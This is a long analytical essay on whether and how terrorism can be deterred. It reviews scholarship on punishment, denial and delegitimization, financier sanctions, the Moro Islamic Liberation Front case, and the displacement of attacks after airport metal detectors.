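Scholars still disagree about how much partial successes can achieve together. Elli Lieberman (2025), in INSS's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, divides the field into "marginalists", who expect deterrence to work on some actors some of the time, and sceptics, who think it cannot work against terrorist organizations.

He counts Almog, Wilner and the British strategist Lawrence Freedman among the marginalists. They expect small successes to accumulate, with each foiled attack and reprisal giving the group another reason to think violence is failing, until it lowers its aims or gives up. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, Kirchofer (2017) found that Israel had achieved "considerable, though certainly not complete, successes" in deterring first Fatah and then Hamas. He also warned that the threat would probably return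 if the conditions that encouraged terrorism remained.

The sceptics' argument goes back to the German military historian Hans Delbrück. A weaker side can avoid a decisive battle it would lose and try to exhaust its opponent over many small fights. It can then succeed without defeating the state's army if it keeps fighting for longer than the state is willing to. The political scientist Emanuel Adler added that when terrorists live among civilians, retaliation damages the state's legitimacy because it kills bystanders. The state therefore cannot use most of its strength, and the group knows it. A reprisal meant to show resolve continues the war of exhaustion that the group chose to fight.

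Both sides can explain why a group keeps fighting after years of being attacked. Marginalists can say it has not yet learned restraint, and sceptics can say the group now knows it can survive. The marginalist view is testable only if its supporters say in advance how soon the group's attacks or ambitions should shrink. Hamas's attack in October 2023 is strong evidence against the belief that repeated rounds of fighting had taught Hamas restraint. It is weaker evidence on whether fences and patrols had discouraged particular attacks before then.

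Sin's distinction between deterring terrorism as a tactic and deterring it as a strategy resolves part of the disagreement. A group may call off a bombing because the target is too well guarded, yet remain fully committed to its war. Much of the marginalists' evidence concerns decisions about particular attacks, while the sceptics are writing about the commitment to war. The sceptics also say less about bankers, host governments and other supporters, who may be unwilling to endure a war of attrition.

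Lieberman rejects both positions. The case studies in his earlier edited book on the subject include groups that gave up force and others that settled for less violence or smaller goals, which is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view. But he thinks the marginalists' remedy leads states into an "attrition trap", in which good defences and limited reprisals make an endless conflict bearable and so prolong it. To escape the trap, he proposes a ground offensive that defeats the group's strategy and proves the state will accept heavy losses. He concedes that such offensives can overextend the state and start new wars of attrition, so the state also has to know when to stop.

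## Which members of a terrorist network can be deterred?

Davis and Jenkins described an al-Qaeda network in which some people had far more to lose than others. Bin Laden might feel he had nothing to lose, but the wealthy Arabs who financed him had fortunes, families and reputations. A large attack needs both kinds of people, so a government may be able to deter someone the bomber depends on even if it cannot deter the bomber.

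### What each member stands to lose

Davis and Jenkins thought the question of whether the United States could deter al-Qaeda was too general to be useful. They preferred to ask whom a given effort might influence, to do or not do what, and under what circumstances, so they listed the roles in the network and what people in each role valued. The table follows their list, with some roles combined, and adds a rough estimate of how easy the people in each role are to find.

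| Role | What the person may value | How easy to find | What might reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders and lieutenants | Power, the cause, family and comrades | Often known by name, but in hiding | Distrust among them, riskier operations, evidence that attacks hurt the cause |
| Financiers | Wealth, standing, family, the cause | Hard to find in advance, sometimes traceable after an attack | Loss of assets, prison, disgrace |
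| Logisticians | Liberty, life, reputation | Hard to tell from ordinary suppliers | Prison, death, disgrace |
| Recruits and foot soldiers | The cause, excitement, family and comrades | Hard to find before they join | Riskier operations, signs that the cause is losing, no rewards for their families |
| Preachers | Status, power, family welfare | Easy, if they preach in public | Warnings, monitoring, loss of funds, criticism from other clerics, prison |
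| Sympathisers | Survival, grievances, the cause | Visible as a community, but not one by one | Hope of a better life, wider debate, signs of which side is winning |

Davis and Jenkins also included the heads of states that support terrorists, who are the easiest of all to find.

The cause appears in most rows of the table. A banker who shares bin Laden's beliefs may accept a lot of risk, and Trager and Zagorcheva claim only that financiers are sometimes less fanatical than other members. A person's role is therefore only a clue to what that person fears losing.

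Many of the measures also lay outside American control. The United States had to rely on the Saudi government to question a donor in Riyadh or restrain a preacher there. Davis and Jenkins wrote that finding ways to apply pressure was the easy part and getting friendly governments to use them was hard. Preachers pose a further problem for a democracy because the public speech that makes them easy to find may be legally protected.

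### From co-opting to crushing

On the top three rungs of Davis and Jenkins's ladder of influence, a government punishes, defeats or crushes an enemy now to deter someone next time. On the highest rung, it destroys one enemy to deter others. Davis and Jenkins thought the war in Afghanistan, which overthrew the Taliban government, would make other governments reluctant to host training camps. Their evidence in 2002 was thin, and consisted largely of asking what state would now want to follow the Taliban's example. They expected the effect to fade unless the United States kept renewing it.

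They also warned that the image of a ladder could mislead, because a government does not have to take the steps one at a time. It can jail a financier, offer a wavering recruit a way home and support a peace process that matters to the recruit's neighbours, all in the same month. Some members become disillusioned but cannot easily leave the group. An amnesty or a safe place to live would raise R, the value to them of refraining.

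Measures aimed at different people can work against each other. Arresting a popular preacher, for example, may drive his congregation towards the group. Davis's *Influencing Violent Extremist Organizations and Their Supporters without Adverse Side Effects* includes tables of likely side effects and ways to reduce them.

### Deterrence by stage

Davis and Jenkins also described the career of a typical al-Qaeda recruit. He started out dissatisfied, met people who introduced him to radical ideas, and perhaps ran small errands for the organization. At a training camp he bonded with others like him. He then returned to ordinary life, sometimes as a student, with instructions to stay out of trouble until his leaders called on him. Plots have stages too, and before September 11 the plotters had to arrange recruits, money, visas, housing and flying lessons.

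Trager and Zagorcheva apply their cost-benefit rule at each stage. The chance of success is lowest at the beginning, because every step could still fail.

Suppose a plot has four stages, each with a 70 percent chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, but a plotter with only the attack left has a 70 percent chance. Suppose also that success is worth 100, giving up is worth 0, and the expected punishment is 30 (a one-in-five chance of losing 150, as in the earlier example).

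| Stages left | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Benefit minus punishment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 24 | −6 | Give up |
| 3 | 34% | 34 | 4 | Continue |
| 2 | 49% | 49 | 19 | Continue |
| 1 | 70% | 70 | 40 | Continue |

An expected punishment just large enough to deter a beginner will not deter plotters at later stages. With a penalty of 150, a chance of punishment just above 16 percent deters a plotter at the start, but the chance has to exceed 47 percent to deter one at the last stage.

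This works only if the threat applies to the early act. If the government punishes only the final attack, a beginner has a 34 percent chance of getting far enough to face the penalty. The plot is then worth about 14 to him, so he goes ahead. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore advise governments to threaten action against early preparations as well as attacks.

Threatening a plotter early has other advantages. By the last stage, he has already spent most of the time and money he could have saved by giving up. Months of training with committed comrades may also have made him value success more.

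The figures are invented, however, and changing them can change the result. If each stage goes well 90 percent of the time, a beginner sees a 66 percent chance of overall success and continues. A beginner who values success at 1,000 also continues, because even a 24 percent chance is then worth 240. Early threats work best on people who are only moderately committed or who doubt that the plot will succeed.

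### Early acts look ordinary

Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that the early stages are often the hardest to detect. A beginner is easier to deter, but the government may be unable to create even a modest chance of punishment. Renting a flat, learning to fly and giving to charity are legal, and almost everyone who does them has innocent reasons.

If 100 people in a population of one million are plotting attacks, a screening method that flags 90 percent of plotters and 1 percent of everyone else will flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged will be plotters.

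Some relatives and neighbours of those 10,000 people may be well placed to notice that a young man has changed. If they expect the police to treat them as suspects whatever they do, they have less reason to report it. Wide suspicion also weakens the promise to leave people alone if they stay out of a plot.

After 2001, some American donors to Muslim charities could not tell which gifts would bring a penalty. *The Laws on Providing Material Support to Terrorist Organizations* (Aziz, 2022) describes investigations of people who had given large sums to three Islamic charities for humanitarian work abroad, with no specific intent to support terrorism. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, documented the case of KindHearts, a charity whose assets the government froze for more than three years without ever designating it as terrorist. Donors facing this uncertainty may stop giving altogether,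 even to charities that have nothing to do with terrorism.

### Can someone else do the job?

Even a well-aimed threat achieves little if the group can easily replace the person deterred. Trager and Zagorcheva thought a shortage of willing people was often only a limited constraint on contemporary terrorist networks.

A threat is far more useful against people with rare skills or connections than against people whom a terrorist group can easily replace. Suppose a threat has an 80 percent chance of deterring each person who could do a certain job. If only one person could do it, there is an 80 percent chance that nobody will. If ten people could do it and each decides independently, the chance that all ten are deterred is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

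Fundraisers whom rich donors trust seem to be in the first category. The 9/11 Commission's staff reported in *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* that the deaths and arrests of several important fundraisers had reduced al-Qaeda's income and made money harder and more expensive to raise and move. These fundraisers were removed by force, so the finding is evidence that they were hard to replace, but not that threats would have made them quit.

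### What happened to the financiers

After September 11, the US Treasury froze financiers' assets and publicly named about 400 people and organizations as terrorists, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The Justice Department prosecuted people for giving terrorist groups "material support". Levitt and Jacobson, researchers at the institute, argued that major donors with legitimate businesses might hesitate to risk their fortunes and reputations.

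Punishing one donor may also deter others. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that this can justify pursuing a financier even when the diplomatic harm outweighs the benefit of stopping that one person. By this reasoning, a government that wants to deter should sometimes respond to an attack more aggressively than one that only wants to remove a threat.

Al-Qaeda was a good test of whether donors can be deterred because it depended on donations. The 9/11 Commission's staff reported that it had needed about $30 million a year before the attacks and raised almost all of it from donors, mostly in the Gulf. Bin Laden did not have the $300 million fortune that many officials attributed to him. Al-Qaeda's funds appeared to fall further after the bombings in Riyadh in May 2003, and the staff thought that closer Saudi scrutiny of donors "may be having a deterrent effect". But Saudi forces had also captured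 or killed fundraisers, and the Saudi public may have become more cautious about giving once the violence reached their country. The staff did not separate these effects.

Some donors did not know where their money was going, so no threat of punishment could deter them. Other donors apparently gave more after the United States attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda could still fund operations "with relative ease", because most attacks were cheap and it no longer had to support the Taliban, training camps or an army.

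In April 2023 Hamas's armed wing announced that it would stop taking donations in bitcoin. It cited concern for "the safety of the donors" as prosecutions increased, according to CoinDesk's *Hamas' Military Wing to Stop Accepting Bitcoin Donations* (2023). The threat of prosecution closed one source of funding, but probably not an important one. DW's *How cryptocurrency fueled Hamas' terror attack on Israel* reports that one Hamas address received about $30,000 in bitcoin in 2019, compared with about $100 million a year from Iran to Hamas and other Palestinian groups. Hamas attacked Israel less than six months after the announcement.

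The broadest evidence covers whole groups. Jo, Phillips and Alley (2025), in *When Do Sanctions on Terrorist Groups Work?*, studied 80 groups that the United States listed as foreign terrorist organizations between 1997 and 2019. They compared each group's attacks in the three years before and after its listing. They credited sanctions with a fall in attacks only if they found evidence of enforcement and no other cause, such as a military campaign, mattered more. Only four of the 80 cases met this test. Attacks fell after listing in many other cases, including most of the first 38 groups, but the researchers could not attribute those declines to sanctions.

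The sanctions hurt the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka. Tamils abroad reportedly supplied 80 to 90 percent of the group's money in the mid-1990s. The US listing in 1997, and later the shock of September 11, made them less willing or able to give. The Tigers tried robbery and extortion but could not make up the loss. Their attacks fell, but a government offensive in 1997 contributed to the fall, so even in this case the effect of the sanctions is hard to isolate. Abu Sayyaf, an Islamist group in the Philippines, got its money from crime and from supporters in neighbouring countries. Little of that money was likely to pass through US banks, and the group's listing, also in 1997, did not seem to hold it back.

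The replacement problem applies to money as well as people. Jo and colleagues rated only four of the first 38 listed groups as highly able to protect or replace their income, compared with about half of the 28 that the United States listed in the decade after September 11. Another Washington Institute analysis described terrorists who had been driven out of the formal banking system and passed money through the accounts of female relatives. An article from ICCT (2022), a counter-terrorism research centre, reported that terrorists had returned to older methods, such as abusing charities, that the authorities had suppressed for a time.

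Counting attacks is an imperfect way to measure deterrence because it misses donors who stopped giving to a group that found other money, and people who never gave because they feared prosecution. The strict test that Jo and colleagues used also excludes cases in which sanctions only helped a military campaign. There is reasonable evidence that threats changed how some people gave and how groups moved money, but much weaker evidence that frightening donors by itself reduces violence.

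### Which threats a democracy may use

Fisher thought that effective deterrence would offend American ideals. He wrote in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* that to frighten off casual sympathisers, the United States would have to announce that it would kill not only leaders but also people who provided money or logistics. By his account, international law permits such killings to prevent a future threat but not to avenge a past attack. This is a problem for deterrence by punishment, because retaliation comes after the act.

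Fisher also considered threats against families, and retold a story that Almog, the retired Israeli general, had published as true. In 2003 an Israeli agent phoned a wealthy merchant in Gaza whose son was preparing a suicide bombing. The agent warned that Israel would demolish the family's home, cut off trade with the father's company and bar the whole family from Israel. The father then talked his son out of the attack. The warning seems to have worked, but it threatened to punish relatives for a crime they had not planned. The story is also a single case, told by the side that made the threat.

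Davis and Jenkins set narrower limits. They would stop payments to the families of dead attackers and, if that failed, withhold travel and business privileges, though they admitted this might be unfair. They thought it "far beyond the pale" to hold people indefinitely in isolation, without a lawyer, on a prosecutor's word.

Fisher's dilemma is much less severe for donors than for bombers. Prison, loss of assets and public disgrace are ordinary penalties, and the Tamil case suggests that legal pressure can reduce donations without threats against anyone's children. But ordinary penalties still need legal safeguards. Donohue (2014) argued that laws against terrorist financing in some sense inevitably create constitutional problems, and that courts are poorly placed to correct them. Safeguards also help deterrence, because donors who can clear their names have more reason to believe that obeying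 the law will protect them.

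## Can people willing to die for a cause be deterred?

Threats of prison or disgrace may deter a movement's financiers, but its core members may be willing to accept both, and even death. Trager and Zagorcheva argued that a state can still deter such people from some acts, because anyone willing to die for a goal also cares about losing it. A government that can make the goal harder to achieve can threaten to do so.

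### Motivation and overlap

Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorist groups by how motivated they are and by how far their goals overlap with what the state could accept. They define motivation as how much people value their political goals over other things, such as life, liberty, property and social standing. Goals overlap if the state, or another government it can influence, could grant part of what the group wants. Both are matters of degree, but dividing each in two gives four cases.

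| | The state could meet some of the group's goals | The two sides' goals are exactly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker motivation | Threaten life, liberty, property or standing, preferably early in a plot | Make the same threats |
| Strong motivation | Threaten the group's political goals, and offer to spare or advance them if it refrains | Expect no lasting deterrence; use force, and make use of any lull |

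Deterrence by denial has a place in all four, since even the most committed group gains less from attacks that fail.

A group's place in the table depends on which state is trying to deter it. A separatist movement's gain may be an equal loss for the local government, while the United States has little stake in the dispute. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the vast majority of the 42 foreign groups then on the US terrorist list cared mainly about a local conflict. Only parts of the al-Qaeda network seemed to have goals that left the United States no room to bargain.

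### Threatening the cause

A local group might gain money or training by working with al-Qaeda, but it would lose out if the United States responded by helping the government the group was fighting. The United States would rather save its resources for al-Qaeda. Both sides may therefore prefer an arrangement in which the group stays away from al-Qaeda and the United States stays out of the group's war.

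Trager and Zagorcheva think strong motivation can make a group easier to deter, provided the threat is to its cause. Suppose a group values its cause at 1,000 and training from al-Qaeda at 50. If accepting the training brings a 20 percent chance of arrests, which the group counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is only 20, so it accepts. But suppose the United States would instead arm the group's local enemy, cutting the group's chance of victory by ten percentage points, a loss of 100. If the group sees a 60 percent chance of that, the expected loss is 60, and it refuses the training. If it valued its cause at 2,000, the expected loss would double to 120.

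The argument weakens if the forbidden act also serves the cause. If the training raised the chance of victory by eight percentage points, it would be worth 80 to the first group and 160 to the second, against expected losses of 60 and 120. Both groups would go ahead with the training, however devoted they were. Threats to a group's cause should therefore work best against side activities, such as sheltering foreign militants, and worst against violence that the group sees as its only way to win.

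The state must also offer something it can later take back. Trager and Zagorcheva give the example of releasing prisoners, which strengthens the group but leaves the state with little to withhold afterwards, and a highly motivated group does not fear their recapture. A benefit the group keeps even if it attacks adds equally to the value of attacking and the value of refraining. Yearly aid, or self-government that depends on a ceasefire, adds only to R, the value of refraining. Irreversible concessions may still reduce a group's grievances, but they give the state no leverage over its behaviour.

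In another version of the bargain, the state tolerates limited violence and threatens to cripple the group if it goes further, as in the 1996 understanding between Israel and Hezbollah. Tolerance risks looking like weakness. The United States retaliated militarily only three times for some 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998, and bin Laden may have concluded that it was unwilling to fight.

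### Punishing a group without finding its members

Betts had objected that terrorists have no known address to retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that states can find more of them than he implies, because many groups have known base areas and because finding the others often depends on how much effort a government makes. They also argue, more originally, that a state can set back a group's goals without finding anyone. A separatist leader may hide for decades, for example, but states know which province he wants to govern and can help keep it from him. A state can give money and weapons to the government a group is fighting, press that government to make no concessions, support the group's rivals, or restrict its fund-raising abroad.

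Threats of force work best when the force would be moderately effective. If an army could easily destroy the group, the state would have little reason to bargain, and if the army could do no damage, the group would have little to fear.

This reply removes the need to locate individuals, but the state still has to know which group was responsible. The group's leaders also have to be able to control their members, or they cannot do what the threat demands.

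### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva tested their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group in the southern Philippines that sought self-rule for the region's Muslims, the Moros. Its founder, Salamat Hashim, broke away from an older separatist movement in 1977. In 2000 the Philippine army overran the MILF's headquarters, Camp Abubakar, but the group kept fighting.

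The MILF had also opened Camp Abubakar to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request, according to intelligence sources that Trager and Zagorcheva cite. Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombings, had trained under MILF protection since 1994. This history makes the case useful because it is usually hard to tell whether a group that refrains from an act has given it up or never wanted to commit it.

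After September 11, the United States threatened to list the MILF as a foreign terrorist organization, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. In 2003 the US ambassador warned that the MILF's area would lose $30 million in American aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. The MILF had also seen some 1,300 US troops join a Philippine operation in 2002 against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller Islamist group nearby. The operation killed several hundred Abu Sayyaf members, although most of the group's leaders survived and moved their violence to another island. If the MILF cooperated, it could expect aid, American restraint and continued talks with the Philippine government about autonomy, all of which Washington and Manila could withdraw.

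The MILF condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States. In 2002 it agreed to set up a joint body with the government to pursue criminals in its territory, and promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf. In mid-2005 it wrote to Abu Sayyaf's leader, Khadaffy Janjalani, and told him to leave, according to the Philippine Star's *MILF expels Janjalani from lair* (2005). *The Philippines* (2008), by the conflict research organization International Crisis Group, credits the joint body with making such expulsions possible. The expulsions helped drive Janjalani to the Sulu islands, where Philippine marines killed him in 2006.

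Getting the MILF to expel these people was closer to compellence than to deterrence, because it was already sheltering them, and it took years. International Crisis Group's *Southern Philippines Backgrounder* (2004) found continuing operational and training links with Jemaah Islamiah more than a year after the first American warnings of 2003. It could not establish whether MILF leaders were unaware of the links, preferred not to ask, or were using them as part of a strategy of fighting while negotiating. The 2000 offensive had made the problem worse by scattering the MILF's forces into smaller units that its leaders found harder to control.

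The break was also incomplete. In 2008 about a dozen foreign jihadists were apparently still living under MILF protection. A 2007 Crisis Group briefing, summarized by the Philippine news site Bulatlat, described a similar number of Jemaah Islamiah members as inactive and under strict orders not to use violence. By then the MILF seems to have been restraining some of the militants it sheltered instead of expelling them.

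### Deterrence or settlement?

In 2014 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) gave up its goal of a separate state in exchange for a larger and more powerful autonomous region, and agreed to demobilize its 40,000 fighters. A transitional regional government took office in 2019. The region held its first parliamentary election in September 2026, and two rival parties linked to the MILF won 61 of the 80 seats, according to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election held in southern Philippine* (2026). The new parliament then chose Abdulraof Macacua, once the MILF's military chief, to lead the region. He beat the MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim, by 51 votes to 27, as Davao Today's *Parliament elects Macacua BARMM Chief Minister* (2026) reported.

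The peace process remains unfinished. In March 2025, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced Murad with Macacua as interim chief minister without consulting the MILF's central committee, according to a column in MindaNews (2026). That July, the MILF stopped disarming its last 14,000 fighters and accused the government of breaking its commitments, according to AP's *Rebels halt decommissioning of forces after accusing Philippines of reneging on peace* (2025). A political scientist warned that the peace could still collapse unless both sides met their remaining commitments by June 2028, according to Murcia (2026) in *Expert*.

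The timing of the MILF's first moves against foreign militants supports deterrence as the explanation. Talks with Manila had begun in the 1990s without ending the group's foreign ties, and the main change after September 11 was American pressure. But Hashim, who had many of the most important personal links to Jemaah Islamiah, died in July 2003, which may have made it easier for his successors to break those ties.

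Later events suggest that the offer mattered at least as much as the threat. Peace talks stalled in late 2006, and the two sides let the joint body lapse in June 2007. Three weeks later, marines entered MILF territory to search for a kidnapped priest, and ten of them were beheaded in the clash that followed. US forces were still in the region, but their presence had not sustained the cooperation. International Crisis Group concluded that the MILF would help against terrorists only if it saw progress in the negotiations.

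American pressure probably helps explain why the MILF began to distance itself from al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah when it did. It does much less to explain why, nine years after Trager and Zagorcheva's article, the group gave up its demand for independence in return for a region it could hope to govern. The article's theory also helps explain the settlement, because autonomy was part of what the MILF stood to lose. But if both the threat and the reward count as deterrence, almost any successful negotiation with an armed group would support the theory. The MILF also had leverage, because Manila wanted its 14,000 fighters to disarm and it could refuse.

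### Deterring several groups at once

A state that threatens every terrorist group may not have the soldiers, spies and diplomats to carry out all its threats. If it threatens only one group, the others can ignore the threat. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that the state promise to concentrate on whichever group is most dangerous, so that each group has a reason to be a little less violent than the rest.

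Suppose two groups each choose a level of violence from 0 (no attacks) to 10, and each gains 10 points per level. The state imposes a penalty of 120 points on the more violent group, or on one of them at random if they tie, and punishes neither if both choose 0. If both choose 10, each has an even chance of the penalty and expects 100 − 60 = 40 points. A group that drops to 9 gets 90 and escapes the penalty. The other then does better by dropping to 8, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0. An agreement to stay at 10 would not hold, because each group would gain by doing less.

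If the penalty is only 80, restraint breaks down. Once one group has dropped to 2, the other gets 10 by dropping to 1, but 100 − 80 = 20 by attacking at full strength and accepting the punishment. The rule therefore works only if the concentrated penalty exceeds everything a group could gain from unlimited violence. Groups engaged in outbidding may even gain from being the most violent.

Trager and Zagorcheva recommend that the state keep a short list of the most dangerous groups and change it often, so that groups off the list still feel threatened. Cheaper measures, such as freezing assets, can cover many more groups.

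### When a quiet group is waiting

Trager and Zagorcheva expect temporary deterrence, a pause before a larger attack, mainly from highly motivated groups with which the state has nothing to trade. They suggest that such pauses may help explain why terrorist attacks in the 1990s became fewer but deadlier. They doubt that these groups would wait very long, because each month of preparation increases the risk of discovery.

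Officials cannot tell from the number of attacks whether a group has accepted a bargain or is waiting to attack, a problem Israel faced with Hamas before October 2023. Evidence about training, weapons and money is more useful. Without it, they may take a lull as proof that their threats have worked.

### Imitators, broken promises and goals with nothing to trade

Any visible concession may encourage other groups to demand the same. Kydd and Walter cite Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide terrorist campaigns between 1980 and 2003, so other groups could easily find examples. Trager and Zagorcheva accept the risk and advise states to make clear that they treat different groups differently, which is difficult when the terms of a deal are public.

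The most militant people may also remain outside a deal. International Crisis Group's *Philippines Terrorism* (2005) warned that MILF members unhappy with their leaders' concessions might leave. In 2017, three years after the peace agreement, militants linked to Islamic State seized the southern city of Marawi, and more than 1,100 people died in five months of fighting.

Each side has reason to doubt the other's promises. A group that disarms loses its means of punishing a government that breaks its word, and a later president may not feel bound by the deal. The government may doubt that the group's leaders can control their followers. Opponents of a deal can exploit this doubt. Bombings in Davao killed 38 people in 2003 and were still a major obstacle to the MILF talks a year later, whether or not the bombers intended that. Outside monitors can help, and an international team helped contain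 the fighting from 2004.

Some goals are hard to compromise on. Of the 42 groups on the US list, Kydd and Walter counted 31 that wanted to overthrow a government, and a government cannot partly grant that demand. The United States might still offer to stay out of the fight, but that would harm the government under attack, which may be an American ally.

Carrying out the threat can also backfire. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success in crushing Islamic Jihad at home may have led one of its leaders, Ayman al-Zawahiri, to turn to new targets and join bin Laden. Once a group believes its local cause is lost, threatening that cause no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

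## Can the prospect of failure or disgrace discourage attacks?

To deter a group by threatening its cause, a government must know which group it is dealing with and have something to offer in return for restraint. Deterrence by denial and deterrence by delegitimization require neither, so they might discourage some attacks by groups that a state cannot identify or bargain with. A cleric who calls a bombing murder, for example, may reach people the police have never heard of.

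### From a guarded target to a changed decision

A guard deters an attack only if the attacker notices the guard, concludes that the attack is more likely to fail, and then chooses to do nothing rather than attack something else.

Hijacking offers some evidence on the first step. US airports tightened passenger screening in 1972, then added metal detectors and police at checkpoints early in 1973. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that the 1973 measures appeared to work better than the 1972 screening. They suggested that would-be hijackers could easily see a metal detector but might not notice closer screening. They also cautioned that, because the measures were introduced so close together, their combined effect may have mattered more than any one of them.

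The second step depends on what the attacker counts as success. Dugan and her co-authors used the US aviation authority's definition, which counts a hijacking as successful if the hijackers take control of the plane, reach their destination and avoid immediate arrest or death. By that definition, the September 11 hijackers failed. A hijacker who wants to live in Cuba has to survive the landing, so police waiting on the runway lower p, his chance of success. They don't lower it for a suicide attacker, and a group that wants publicity may be satisfied with a failed attempt.

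A visible failure can also discourage imitators. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a run of successful ones. In earlier work they describe, Robert Holden estimated that each successful US hijacking for ransom between 1968 and 1972 led to two further attempts on average, while failed hijackings led to none.

### Guarding, blocking and absorbing

Sin lists three variants of denial that scholars developed for terrorism, including defensive and behavioural denial. Defensive denial strengthens the target with measures such as guards and metal detectors. Behavioural denial prevents a specific action that an attack requires, such as travelling to a training camp or buying explosives. A no-fly list, for example, can work long before an attack, but it also affects innocent travellers.

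The third variant, resilience, reduces the effect of an attack that gets through. Gas masks, emergency plans and a quick return to normal life lower B, the value of success, even if p stays the same. Israel's missile defence combines two variants, since it stops rockets and lets daily life continue. Resilience should work best against a group that uses terror to disrupt a society or force a change of policy. A group that wants revenge still gets it from the deaths, and one that wants attention may respond to a calm public with a larger attack. START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, treated the idea that resilience strengthens deterrence as a hypothesis that needed evidence.

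### What happened after the metal detectors

Before January 1973, hijackers seized more than 16 planes worldwide in an average quarter. The number dropped almost immediately after US airports installed metal detectors, which airports elsewhere soon adopted. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, used data up to 1972 to forecast what would have happened without compulsory screening. He estimated 41 to 67 additional hijackings between 1973 and 1976, compared with the 11 that took place. He also thought the programme's costs "appear enormous". His forecast assumed that pre-1973 patterns would have continued, which is uncertain because hijackings came in waves.

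Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked whether terrorists had simply turned to other kinds of attack. They counted transnational terrorist attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They then modeled how the count for each type depended on recent counts for all types, and tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began, so they could detect a fall in one type of attack alongside a rise in another.

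They found that metal detectors were associated with about 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve planes and 7 more assassinations. After the United States fortified its missions in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations increased in the long run. Attackers could wait for diplomats and soldiers to leave the protected compounds.

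The same study found no noticeable long-term effect from President Reagan's "get tough" policy, which combined two anti-terrorism laws in 1984 with an air raid on Libya in 1986. Denial had a clearer effect on terrorists' behavior than punishment, although the drop in hijackings did not mean less terrorism overall.

### How strong is the evidence for displacement?

Displacement is a shift of attacks to other targets, methods or places when one is blocked. Enders and Sandler's figures add up to about five more attacks per quarter, but the evidence for an overall increase is weak. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour. Five of the studies they analysed concerned airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website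 that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that these five combined showed about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. Taken together, the two changes were not statistically significant. Four of the five studies covered the same two decades, so their results are not fully independent.

Dugan and her colleagues examined 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, with their fullest data on the 828 before 1986. They separated terrorists from hijackers with other motives, such as ransom or a flight to Cuba. The 1973 measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. Cuba's decision to make hijacking a crime also reduced the number of planes diverted there.

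If that result is right, the metal detectors cannot have pushed many terrorists from hijackings into kidnapping and murder. Some of the rise in other attacks may have had separate causes. The two studies used different data and methods, so neither refutes the other. Researchers often cite the metal detectors as proof that terrorists respond to defences and that they switch targets, but this evidence is too weak to settle either claim. Attacks on trains, metros and buses began in the early 1970s and became more frequent and deadly in later decades, according to ICCT (2023). That is consistent with displacement from aviation, but also with a general growth in terrorism.

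Janice Gross Stein and Ron Levi looked for better evidence in criminology, where researchers can run experiments. A police force might assign extra patrols to randomly chosen streets, then compare crime there with crime on streets without the extra patrols. Researchers can also count crimes on neighbouring streets to see whether offenders have moved. A quasi-experiment makes a similar comparison without random assignment.

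From such studies of individual offenders, gangs and mafias, Stein and Levi (2023) concluded in *Testing Deterrence by Denial* that denial would probably not displace terrorism. Criminologists have even found that protecting one place can reduce crime in unguarded places nearby. Physical barriers and guards appeared able to deter, while public surveillance was less effective. Stein and Levi attributed denial's effect to a higher risk of failure. This may help explain the weaker result for cameras, which often threaten an offender with arrest afterwards but do little to stop the crime.

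The comparison is most persuasive for attackers who choose local targets and plan little. Someone who finds a shop guarded may go home, but an organization that has trained a team for months has a reason to find another use for the team. Gangs and mafias are a better comparison than lone burglars because they can plan too, but they usually want money and have less reason to accept certain death.

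### When displacement is still a gain

The attack in the earlier example was worth 20 to the group, because the group had an even chance of gaining 100 and expected to lose 30 through punishment. Suppose the target is an airliner, and the group could instead bomb a bus with the same chance of success and expected punishment. A successful bus bombing is worth only 70 to the group, so attempting one is worth 35 − 30 = 5. If new security halves the chance of success against the airliner, the value of that attack falls to 25 − 30 = −5, and the group bombs the bus. To make the group give up, the government would also have to reduce the group's chance of success against the bus below about 43 percent.

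The government still gains if the bus attack does less harm. If the airliner bombing would kill 200 people and the bus bombing 20, the expected number of deaths falls from 100 to 10. But the government may consider the second attack worse than the first, even though the group must prefer the first or it would have chosen the second already. A hijacking can end with every passenger released, while a successful assassination always kills someone. The shift that Enders and Sandler found may therefore have been harmful even if the total number of attacks had stayed the same.

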